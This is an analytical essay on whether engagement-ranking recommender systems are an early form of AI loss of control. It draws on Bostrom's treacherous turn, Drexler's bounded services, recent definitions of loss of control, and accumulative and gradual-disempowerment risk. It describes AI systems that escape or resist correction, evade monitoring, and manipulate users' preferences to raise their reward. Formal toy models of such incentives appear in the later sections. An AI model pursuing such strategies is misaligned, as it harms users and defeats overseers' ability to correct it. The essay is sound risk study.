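Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had made the argument about benefits for alignment in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They call a recommender system aligned to the extent that it serves users' values, especially what users would want with more information and time to think. An aligned system might let someone describe a goal such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends in ordinary language, and adjust its recommendations to help. In October 2021 they added a note accepting Shah's point that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative".

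Vendrov did not accept the point about agency. He replied that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share of all recommenders, can produce and carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that these systems work in a changing world that constantly presents new situations, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers often use.

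Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Most reinforcement learning systems he knew of seemed to him to repeat what had worked well in the past. He thought some of the very largest projects might be exceptions, and named AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

A new order of videos in someone's feed is weak evidence that the system planned it. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order nobody has seen before, although nobody planned it. A recommender may likewise produce a new order because it scores each video separately. The order is planned only if the system chose the early videos because of what they would lead to later.

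Long-horizon training does give early items credit for later rewards, but a system trained this way could arrive at a sequence of items in two ways. Suppose it often shows a gym video, then a diet video, then one about steroids, because people who watch all three stay for hours. It may have repeated this sequence because it worked when some users happened to follow it. Or it may have used a model of how each video changes a viewer to work out a sequence that nobody had followed. Shah's description fits the first case and Vendrov's fits the second. Removing all the diet videos could help distinguish them, since a system that plans might find another sequence immediately, whereas one that repeats past successes would need another round of trial and error. Neither man cited an experiment like this.

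Whether a recommender plans a harmful strategy or finds it by trial and error may not matter much to the viewer. The damage is the same, and a platform with a billion users can run an enormous number of trials in an afternoon. But the difference is crucial to Bostrom's argument. An AI that had to learn by trial and error how to escape from its makers would probably fail many times first, and they would notice. The treacherous turn requires an AI that can work out, without trying it, that an early attempt would fail.

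Shah's list of exceptions would be longer today, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents that carry out long tasks. The agent in AISI's test changed its approach when someone challenged it, which is much closer to planning than anything Shah or Vendrov described in a feed. This weakens Shah's general claim about reinforcement learning, but it does not show that recommender systems plan, since they have a much narrower range of actions and are trained differently.

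### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four forms that a very capable AI might take. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives in the world. A tool, like ordinary software, is not designed to pursue goals of its own. A recommender system is far less capable than the systems Bostrom had in mind, but we can still ask which of the four it most resembles.

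The engineers who maintain a feed would probably call it a tool. Bostrom did not think this label guaranteed safety. Software that searches a very large space for whatever best meets a formal criterion may find something that meets it in a way nobody intended. A ranking system that searches millions of videos for those that will produce the most watch time has this problem on a small scale.

A feed is also a little like an oracle. Opening the app is similar to asking "What should I look at?", and the ranked list is the answer. But the user never phrased the question, and the operator judges the answer by what the user does next. For a single request, the system is like a genie, since it ranks the items and then stops until the app sends another. However, the operator gives the command, and the result affects the user.

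A recommender system most resembles a sovereign in how long it runs without new instructions. It operates all year under a standing instruction to raise a score, and nobody approves each choice. But it can only choose and order the items it is given, while a sovereign could buy a company or build a factory if that served its goal. The recommender is therefore best described as a tool with a standing instruction.

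### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that studies of advanced AI had relied too much on the picture of a single mind pursuing its own goals. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute published the report. Drexler proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new services. His example was a translation system, which could know a great deal about the world and become much better than any human translator without any aim beyond translating.

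Recommendation fits this account easily, since ordering items is a bounded task. But bounded services can still do harm in Drexler's account, so a recommender system can be a serious problem without being an agent. He warned of seductive services that are "detrimental, yet welcomed by their targets", and noted that AI was already making games more addictive and building "comfortable filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what suits them. He expected more advanced AI to have enormous scope to please the people it harms.

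His discussion of oracles explains how this can happen. Suppose an oracle gives a client advice *a*. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the client follows it, and *V*(*a*) the value of the result if they do. An oracle built to produce good results in the world would choose the advice with the highest *p*(*a*) × *V*(*a*), assuming that nothing is gained when the client ignores it. It can raise this score by making the advice more persuasive, for example by playing down the risks. Drexler's alternative is to choose the advice with the highest *V*(*a*), so that manipulating the client's decision would not raise the oracle's score.

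Suppose someone on a feed has a 20% chance of watching a prank video, which would be worth 2 to them, and a 5% chance of watching a documentary, which would be worth 5. The first kind of oracle would recommend the prank, because multiplying probability by value gives 0.40 for the prank and 0.25 for the documentary. Drexler's kind would recommend the documentary. Ranking by engagement is even further from Drexler's proposal than the first oracle is, because it adds up predicted responses with no separate term for value. A video's value to the viewer affects the ranking only if it affects the response.

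Drexler's solution would be difficult to use by itself. A feed that ignored *p*(*a*) might fill up with excellent lectures that nobody starts. He recognised that competition would also work against it. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will often win even when it is harmful, just as false news stories can attract the most attention.

Drexler's view of reinforcement learning supports Shah's position. Drexler thought it was a mistake to treat reinforcement learning systems as agents that seek reward. During training, software runs a model, records the results and adjusts the model, using the reward as a guide. The finished model need not value the reward. Similarly, watch time can shape a recommender system without being something the system wants.

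But Drexler also wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He was concerned that several services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. A platform might have one model that ranks posts, another that predicts who is about to stop using the app, and a third that decides when to send notifications. Each model does a bounded task, but together they might target someone who is trying to use the app less, by sending an alert when that person is most likely to give in, even though no single model contains that strategy.

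### The company as the optimiser

Vendrov and Nixon described what drives engagement upwards more broadly, as an optimisation process involving thousands of engineers, advanced machine learning and a significant fraction of the world's computing power. One could conclude that the ranking model is only a component, and that the real optimiser is the whole loop of algorithm, engineers, metrics and company.

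In rough outline, the loop starts when an engineer proposes a change, such as playing the next video automatically. The company gives the change to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. If the chosen metric rises, the company keeps the change and may promote the engineer. Then the loop repeats. It can select for long-term effects even if the ranking model optimises only for immediate responses, because the company may measure whether people are still using the app months later. A change that makes people more dependent on the app can therefore survive even if the engineer didn't intend that and the software wasn't optimising for it.

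The loop is also much more like an agent than the ranking model is. If a regulator bans one feature, the company can look for another with the same effect, hire lawyers to challenge the ban, and lobby for a different law. Nielsen's doubt that society could easily switch off Facebook or X is about this kind of resistance.

One objection is that this description would make almost every firm a case of AI risk. In 1960, a cigarette manufacturer could test different blends, keep the ones that sold best and fight attempts to regulate them, without any AI. If a company counts as part of an AI system whenever it optimises something harmful, AI safety would have to include tobacco and casinos. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence excluded corporations. Drexler argued for keeping the parts separate because the development process, the training software and the trained model have different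 implicit goals. He thought that distinguishing between them made AI systems easier to understand and control.

The objection is right about planning. When managers and lawyers do the planning, the danger is a powerful company with bad incentives, which people have known about for centuries. But the software may also contribute something the managers could not do themselves, by choosing different items for each user every few seconds and adjusting the next ones to how that user reacted. A tobacco company could not adapt its cigarettes to each smoker in this way.

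One way to separate the two is to imagine that the company keeps its staff, business model and metrics but replaces the learned ranking with a simple rule, such as showing the newest posts first. If most of the harm disappears, the learned ranking was responsible for much of it, and there is a reasonable case for treating it as an AI problem. If the harm stays about the same, the cause is the business or what people post, and AI safety researchers have no special expertise to offer. In either case, the loop may be the right thing for a regulator to examine.

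### What counts as losing control

Whether anyone has lost control of a recommender system depends heavily on how we define loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is the definition most likely to influence governments, since the report reviews the evidence on advanced AI for policymakers and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

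Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require an AI to have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. These capabilities include making and carrying out plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. They distinguish such scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems, which they discuss under reliability.

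A system that only ranks videos appears to fall outside this definition. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a variety of tasks, and ranking is one specialised function. An operator can also usually change the ranking without much technical difficulty. However, Bengio and colleagues note that developers frequently adapt general-purpose models to particular applications, so a feed that relied on an adapted language model might come within the report's scope, though it would still have to meet the condition about how hard it is to regain control.

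Some of the causes Bengio and colleagues describe do apply to recommender systems. One is "goal misspecification", in which a developer gives an AI a goal that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. Engagement is such a proxy if the operator aims to serve its users, though it may be exactly the right goal if the operator aims to sell advertising. When they discuss how deployment affects the risk, Bengio and colleagues also list personalised interactions through social media as one channel through which an AI could affect the world. A recommender system has a great deal of access to people through this channel, but it cannot use that access in a plan against its operator.

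The report concentrates on active loss of control, in which an AI undermines oversight. In the passive form, people gradually hand over important decisions to AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as reasons this might happen. Recommender systems resemble the passive form more closely. Editors once chose the stories on a newspaper's front page, and ranking models now make similar choices for a very large audience. An operator that wants to make its feed less compelling may fear losing users to competitors.

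Other authors disagree about how severe a case must be to count as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because it interprets that definition as covering only catastrophic and existential risks, which need a different kind of emergency response from lesser failures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It quotes an AI policy practitioner who said the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and notes that a chatbot getting around one of its restrictions is technically an example.

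*Signals in the Noise* also gives a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which an operator has lost control if a system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. Engineers can usually return a recommender system to an earlier state by reinstalling last month's model. But if the feed has caused a preference shift among users, that shift may be slow or impossible to reverse. The old model will then be ranking videos for people who want different things, and its next round of training will use their new behaviour.

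*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest definition: someone is in control if they can set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The paper points out that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. By its definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. It adds that control depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. Someone who opens an app to answer a message and is still scrolling an hour later has lost a little control over their evening, while the operator's control over the app is unaffected.

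Chin and colleagues also say that a working control loop must sense what is happening, decide what to do and then intervene. Each step can fail, and sensing can fail because a measurement is distorted or arrives too late. An operator that records clicks but doesn't measure whether users are worse off has a faulty sensor in this sense, so it may not know that it should change the feed, even if it is fully able to.

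Under this definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and Chin and colleagues say this has long been possible. Recommender systems easily meet the definition, but so do many other things that stop people from achieving their goals, including a flood or a rail strike. Meeting it is therefore little evidence that a recommender system closely resembles the AI in Bostrom's argument.

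### A test for proto-loss-of-control

None of these definitions identifies the early form of loss of control that supporters of a wider scope have in mind. The following test is a new proposal and does not come from any of the authors above. A recommender system is in proto-loss-of-control if it meets all three conditions:

1. The system raises its proxy objective at its users' expense.
2. It does so partly by changing the users.
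3. The people responsible for it do not correct it in practice.

The first condition requires comparing the present system with another ranking that the operator could have used. Engagement must be higher under the present system, and users must be worse off. Showing that users are worse off requires a separate measure of their welfare, such as how much they sleep or whether they say a week later that the time was well spent. Heavy use alone doesn't show this, because people also spend many hours on things that are good for them. Shah's doubts about the evidence apply mainly to this condition.

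The second condition separates a preference shift from simpler ways of exploiting people. A misleading headline can gain clicks and leave readers worse off, but it doesn't change what they want, and they may learn to ignore the next one. If a feed has made someone want more of what harms them, they are more likely to keep clicking. The change in the user must also help produce the extra engagement. People who discover jazz through a feed have changed too, but that wouldn't count as a loss of control unless it was making them worse off.

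The third condition is met when the operator knows about the harm, or could easily find out, and has the means to reduce it but leaves the system as it is. An ordinary mistake that the operator discovers in March and fixes in May does not meet the condition. The reason for leaving the system alone could be profit, fear of a competitor, neglect, or the fear of personal blame that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.

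A cigarette company could satisfy similar conditions, since nicotine changes what smokers want and the companies kept selling it. The test is specific to AI only because its first two conditions refer to what the system does. The learned ranking must have found the harmful method itself. If a manager deliberately orders a feature that makes people dependent, the manager is responsible in the usual way, and calling it a loss of control would hide that responsibility.

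A system could meet all three conditions and still be far from Bostrom's scenario. In proto-loss-of-control, other people prevent correction. Managers may be unwilling to give up revenue, and shareholders may support them. A court order or a new owner could overcome this, and the software would not interfere. If engineers halve the weight on comments, the system ranks posts by the new weights. It does not hide what it is doing before the change or restore the old weights afterwards. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI itself resists correction, and would expect the court order and act before it arrived.

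In Bostrom's scenario, people also permanently lose the ability to correct the system. A recommender system might conceivably have the same effect without resisting anyone. Correcting it depends on users complaining, journalists investigating, and voters and politicians caring enough to act, and all of them may use the same feeds. If those feeds left enough of them satisfied with a harmful system, or too divided to agree on what was wrong with it, nobody would tell the engineers to change its weights, even though they could still do so quickly.

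## Can gradual harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

If feeds left people too satisfied or too divided to demand a correction, the damage would build up over years, with no clear point at which it became serious. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, by contrast, a superintelligence takes control and people never regain it. Several researchers have argued that slow damage from many less powerful AI systems could end just as badly.

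### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger may be small, because earlier harms have already used up society's ability to absorb shocks. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

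Her causal path comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It begins with a local disturbance, such as a software fault in one AI model. The disturbance spreads to whatever depends on that model, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. The effects of several disturbances then combine and reinforce one another. In one of her examples, citizens resist government surveillance, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker. Eventually society crosses a threshold, and another small shock suddenly changes its condition.

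To show how this could happen, Kasirzadeh imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040 that she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People struggle to tell authentic documents from fabricated ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that attempts to restore order falter. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

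Recommender systems play a secondary role in this scenario. AI assistants embedded in them steadily pressure each person and adjust that pressure to the person's responses, which helps explain the distrust in 2040. The cyberattack does the immediate damage, and the feeds make it harder to recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further than the fall of Rome did, but a weak reason to expect it to last forever. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because economies and supply chains recovered from it. The accumulative hypothesis is by definition about unrecoverable collapse, so the scenario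 has to include a reason why nobody could ever rebuild, but it mostly gives reasons why rebuilding would be difficult.

### Other accounts of a slow catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow catastrophe that begins with some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises a measured quantity. He expected companies to increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces to make people feel safe by hiding their own failures.

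For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Christiano thought this would stop working once the economy became too complex for human reasoning to repair and people had to leave the repairs to more systems pursuing measurable goals. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He called this outcome "going out with a whimper". He also described a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while doing so gains them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them might stop cooperating at the same time, and people would be too dependent on them to recover.

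Ranking by engagement fits the first half of Christiano's argument well, though his post does not mention feeds. A recommender system can measure within seconds whether someone clicked, but not whether that person understands the world better a year later. The second half fits less well. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work over to AI with taking on 100 billion employees. Anyone who later wanted to reverse the decision would have no other workforce, and the employees could stop them. Society does not depend on a video feed in this way. If an operator replaced its ranking model, some people would complain about their recommendations, but essential services such as electricity would continue.

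Content selection is more central to *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, considered software that makes people better at persuading others, including systems that choose what someone reads in order to push them towards a particular view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay is labelled "speculation". It quotes the writer Wei Dai, who predicted a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion.

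Kokotajlo expected persuasion to improve slowly and defences to improve too, although he used the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" He predicted that people's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, but not massively. He thought even a small decline would matter because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving its problems, including how to make AI safe. Wars and revolutions might also become more likely.

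Such a change could become permanent if people used the tools on themselves. Someone who wanted to become a more faithful believer in a cause might ask the software for help. Once it had worked, they would not want to undo it. A feed that ranks by engagement works somewhat differently, because nobody has given it a doctrine to promote. It may show opposite doctrines to two neighbours if each keeps watching. The likely result is a divided society, which may govern itself badly but is not locked into one set of values.

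*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation of why gradual harms could become permanent. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still function. The paper compares this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' cooperation. Competition pushes companies and governments in the same direction, because those that insist on keeping people in charge lose to those that don't, and none of this requires an AI to plan it.

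"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford food or land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Either outcome could last. In the past, people who had no other influence could still strike, disobey orders or revolt, but strikes would not threaten an economy that doesn't need human workers, and automated police might detect a revolt before it began.

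Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that badly harms its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which limits how much harm it can do. If AI systems could create, spread and consume ideas among themselves, this limit would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues see recommender systems as a forerunner. These systems, together with repeated experiments on users, have already made content more addictive, and people who make videos or write posts cater to the algorithms' quirks. Kulveit and colleagues fear future AI that would be far better at exploiting the same human weaknesses.

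But a present-day recommender system needs human viewers, so it lacks the feature that makes disempowerment permanent in their argument. Its operator can sell advertising because those viewers have money, so a feed that ruined its whole audience would also ruin the operator. The system has taken over some work from editors, but not from the nurses, soldiers and taxpayers whose cooperation gives the public its power. People who are worse off because of a feed can still strike or vote, though it is a worry that they might become less likely to do so when they have good reason to.

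### Testing the argument against Bostrom's definition

A catastrophe does not have to be sudden to count as existential. Kasirzadeh presents Bostrom as a leading source of the view that existential catastrophes are decisive events, and quotes Toby Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included a slow route, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. In this "whimper", evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom added that a whimper might take a long time and still matter for present policy, because choices made soon could determine whether it happens.

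Bostrom's definition also requires permanence, which is much harder to establish. Suppose feeds made an entire generation anxious, lonely and badly informed. That would be a terrible harm, but it would fall outside the definition if the generation's grandchildren could live well.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), draws the same boundary. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and one of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Their AI risks at this level include a failure of democratic institutions after disinformation has broken up people's shared picture of reality. This is close to what critics of social media fear most, and the chapter places it below the existential level. Grey and Segerie also consider it possible, but extremely improbable,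 that a collapse would be one from which no civilisation ever recovers.

This counts heavily against the ending of the MISTER scenario as a direct route to existential catastrophe, as does Bostrom's remark to Read about the collapse of civilisation. Gradual disempowerment meets the definition more easily because it doesn't require a collapse. Even a rich and orderly world would have permanently lost its potential if people could never again influence their future. But such a world requires AI that can do nearly all human work, and recommender systems contribute very little to that.

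For feeds to be a direct existential risk, a harmful shift in preferences would have to pass from parents to children and reach practically every society, since one country that escaped it could show the others what they had lost. The shift would also have to survive changes in technology, and social media companies have so far had trouble keeping even their own users when a newer product came along. A future feed that wrote its own content and followed people throughout their lives might meet these conditions, but that is an argument about future systems rather than current ones.

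### Feeds as a risk factor

A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. For example, a war between great powers might leave most people alive but end the cooperation that keeps nuclear weapons or dangerous AI under control. Recommendation feeds could be a risk factor if they damage the shared knowledge people need to agree on what the danger is, or the coordination they need to respond to it.

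Gradual harms could add to existential risk by making society worse at containing other dangers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a potentially existential danger, such as a race to release an unsafe AI system, has a 20% chance of arising, and that society would then have a 10% chance of failing to contain it. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If poor public debate raises the chance of failure to 15%, the risk rises to 3%. Even a simple ranking model that any engineer could switch off could cause such an increase by damaging public debate.

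Even temporary damage could contribute to an existential catastrophe if it is present when society faces the danger. If feeds confused public debate for twenty years and governments made their irreversible decisions about AI during those years, the debate would recover too late to change them. Kokotajlo similarly said that what matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any AI takes over. Weaker collective judgement would make that point come sooner.

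This gives supporters of a wider scope a better argument than the claim that feeds could end civilisation by themselves. But the same argument would extend the scope to bad schools, corruption and long recessions, which are also risk factors because they make societies worse at handling danger. To compare feeds with these, researchers would need to know how much feeds harm public decisions and how much that harm raises *f*. Experiments on platforms can partly answer the first question by measuring effects on attitudes, but no experiment can answer the second directly, because it concerns a crisis that has not happened.

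### What carries over from feeds to chat assistants

Harm that builds up slowly may also be easy to miss. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper from Arizona State University, argues that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use when it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper calls this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. Every post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps showing someone the same narrow range of views. Likewise, a tester who reads a thousand replies from a chat assistant and finds nothing wrong has not established that the assistant is safe to confide in every evening for a year.

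Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook such harms. A gradual change has no striking moment that attracts attention. Its cause is also uncertain, since someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it or may use it because they are isolated. Finally, averages can hide differences between people. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

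They then set out how a feed and a chat assistant might influence people through the same steps:

| Step | Feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Records clicks, follows and viewing time | Receives requests, corrections and personal disclosures |
| Inference | Estimates what will interest or engage the user | Interprets the user's goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Personalisation | Selects and ranks available items | Adapts explanations, questions and advice |
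| Influence | Repeated exposure and other users' approval | Reassurance and recommendations in conversation |
| Updating | Uses new behaviour in later rankings | Uses the conversation or stored memories in later replies |

Li and colleagues suspect that the loop is tighter in an assistant than in a feed. A feed mainly chooses among existing items, whereas an assistant can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It can use what people tell it in their own words and, with memory switched on, use it again weeks later. It may also advise the same person about their job, marriage and purchases, so what it infers about them in one area can affect its advice in another.

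Their main example is a person who keeps talking to an assistant about conflicts with other people. Agreeable replies encourage the person to come back and reveal more. If the system keeps these details without the person's understanding or permission, it has invaded their privacy. If it later uses their insecurities to steer them towards a hidden aim, it is manipulating them. Sycophancy, or undue agreement, may have kept the conversation going long enough for both harms to occur.

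Li and colleagues ran no experiment. They call the tighter loop a hypothesis and say that the studies they cite do not establish the full sequence from agreement to manipulation. One of those studies, a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, found no significant effect from the type of chatbot use that researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this could be because people who were already struggling used it more. Li and colleagues want longer studies that follow the same users and change one feature at a time, such as memory.

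They build on Kasirzadeh's work but do not defend her conclusion. They ask for attention to accumulative harm alongside existential threats, without assuming that the two are equally severe. Their thesis gives a reason to look for slow harms that ordinary tests would miss, but not to think that these harms would be permanent.

### Do societies adapt?

One objection is that people have worried about many new media and then learned to live with them. Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the harm but omit feedback that limits it. He says people mostly watch in their scenarios, whereas historically they have organised. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently,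 writers' unions have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička concludes that societies are unlikely to slide into disempowerment without serious attempts at revolt.

Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a larger place in these scenarios, but he somewhat overstates its absence. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says it is an open question when stabilising feedback would stop containing the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and explain why AI might defeat it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also gives the example of the printing press. Europe adapted to it, but many people died in the meantime, as printing spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly helped bring about the Thirty Years' War.

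Society has already adapted somewhat to social media. Kulveit and colleagues write that it has "slowly and painfully" become more aware of spam, online radicalisation, addiction and the dangers of feed algorithms. They call such learned defences cultural "antibodies", and they fear that more capable AI will produce new hazards faster than people can learn to recognise them. That concern applies more to future systems than to feeds people have been arguing about for years.

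The main reply to the objection is that people need judgement to adapt, and feeds may weaken that judgement. A town with lead pipes can replace them once its residents understand why they are ill, but lead also impairs the thinking they need to understand it. The residents may still work out the problem before the lead has done enough damage to stop them, so the reply does not show that adaptation must fail. The outcome depends on whether people learn about a medium faster than the medium reduces their ability to learn.

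Researchers could test the adaptation view. It predicts that experienced users become harder to mislead, that operators and governments correct each new harm faster than the last, and that people who leave a feed for a few months regain any judgement they had lost. It also predicts that if one country reformed its feeds and did better, others would copy it.

If the opposing view is right, people should become worse at recognising harm from a feed the longer they use it. Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to a feed ranked by engagement and others to one that shows the newest posts first, then ask everyone to assess the same evidence about social media. If the first group did worse, and still did worse long after leaving the feed, this would strongly support the view. Longer delays between discovering a harm and correcting it would be weaker evidence, because lobbying can also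 cause delays. A comparison with gambling might help, since gambling companies also lobby but do not choose what most people read about gambling. To show that the damage was permanent, researchers would have to find it even in children who grew up after the feeds had changed.

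## What formal models and simulations show about engagement optimisation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that feeds already change what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them things they already like to click on, because it can choose items more successfully for someone whose clicks it can predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gains by making users more extreme. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and invited readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. If he is right, feeds are a small, early case of a machine raising its own reward by altering the world, in this case users' minds.

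Critics replied that Russell gave no evidence this was happening. They accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do it, but doubted that current ones could. Changing what someone wants is hard, and a system might gain far more by showing people what they already like. A feed can also make someone's clicks more predictable without changing their preferences. If it introduces them to a good video channel, they may reliably click on the next episode because they now know the channel exists.

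A commenter on *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a forum post about a video on the evidence, suggested a question to make the disagreement precise. If extreme political content did not make anyone's views more predictable, would training still produce a feed full of it? The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. In that case the feed might still make people more extreme, but that effect would not explain why training had produced the feed.

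Running this test directly requires stopping users from changing, which no platform can do with real people. Researchers can run it on simulated users, because they write the rules for how those users change.

### How a longer horizon creates the incentive

Suppose a feed can show a user either a neutral item or a provocative one. The user clicks on the neutral item with probability 0.4. They click on the provocative item with probability 0.3 the first time they see it, but seeing it once makes them like it more, and from then on the probability is 0.7.

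A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.3 and shows the neutral item. The user never acquires the taste, so the comparison comes out the same way next time. A long-horizon system compares the expected clicks from whole sequences:

| Number of steps | Always neutral | Always provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

The ten-step figure for the provocative item is 0.3 + 9 × 0.7. The user and the items are the same in every row, so the incentive to change the user comes entirely from the horizon. The system does not need to look far ahead to have this incentive. If it counts clicks over an endless series of steps and discounts them by a factor of γ per step, the provocative item has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.25.

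Myopia protects this user only until a system shows them the provocative item by accident. If a bandit method tries it once, the user's probability of clicking rises to 0.7. Once the system's estimates reflect this change, even a myopic system will keep showing the provocative item, although it had no incentive to create the user's taste for it.

The numbers also do not measure harm. A drama with a slow first episode could produce the same table, and few people would object if a feed persuaded them to try it. The user has not become more predictable in Russell's sense either, because someone who always guesses the more likely outcome will be right 70% of the time whether the probability of a click is 0.3 or 0.7. Russell's argument also depends on predictable people being easier to please, and researchers have modelled predictability and ease of pleasing in different ways.

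### Systems that learn to change simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender system whose only task is to predict what users will click. It can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour.

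They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system does it. In the example above, an incentive to show the provocative item is present over ten steps, but it stays hidden from the myopic system. A long-horizon system might also fail to pursue it, perhaps because the effect of one exposure is too small to detect in noisy data. Russell claims that real feeds pursue the incentive, but the arithmetic shows only that it can be present.

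Krueger and colleagues then built simple tests of whether myopic training keeps such incentives hidden. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more at the present step but costs a full point at the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ set to 0, the agent was supposed to ignore the next step and defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

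Adding population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth, changed the result. Agents trained in large populations often cooperated, even though the reward and γ were the same as before. One reason is that the copies are compared after several steps, so selection can favour those that happen to invest in the future. A company's own product tests can have the same effect on a myopic ranking model. Even without this selection, agents trained with a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs with γ at 0. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will be myopic.

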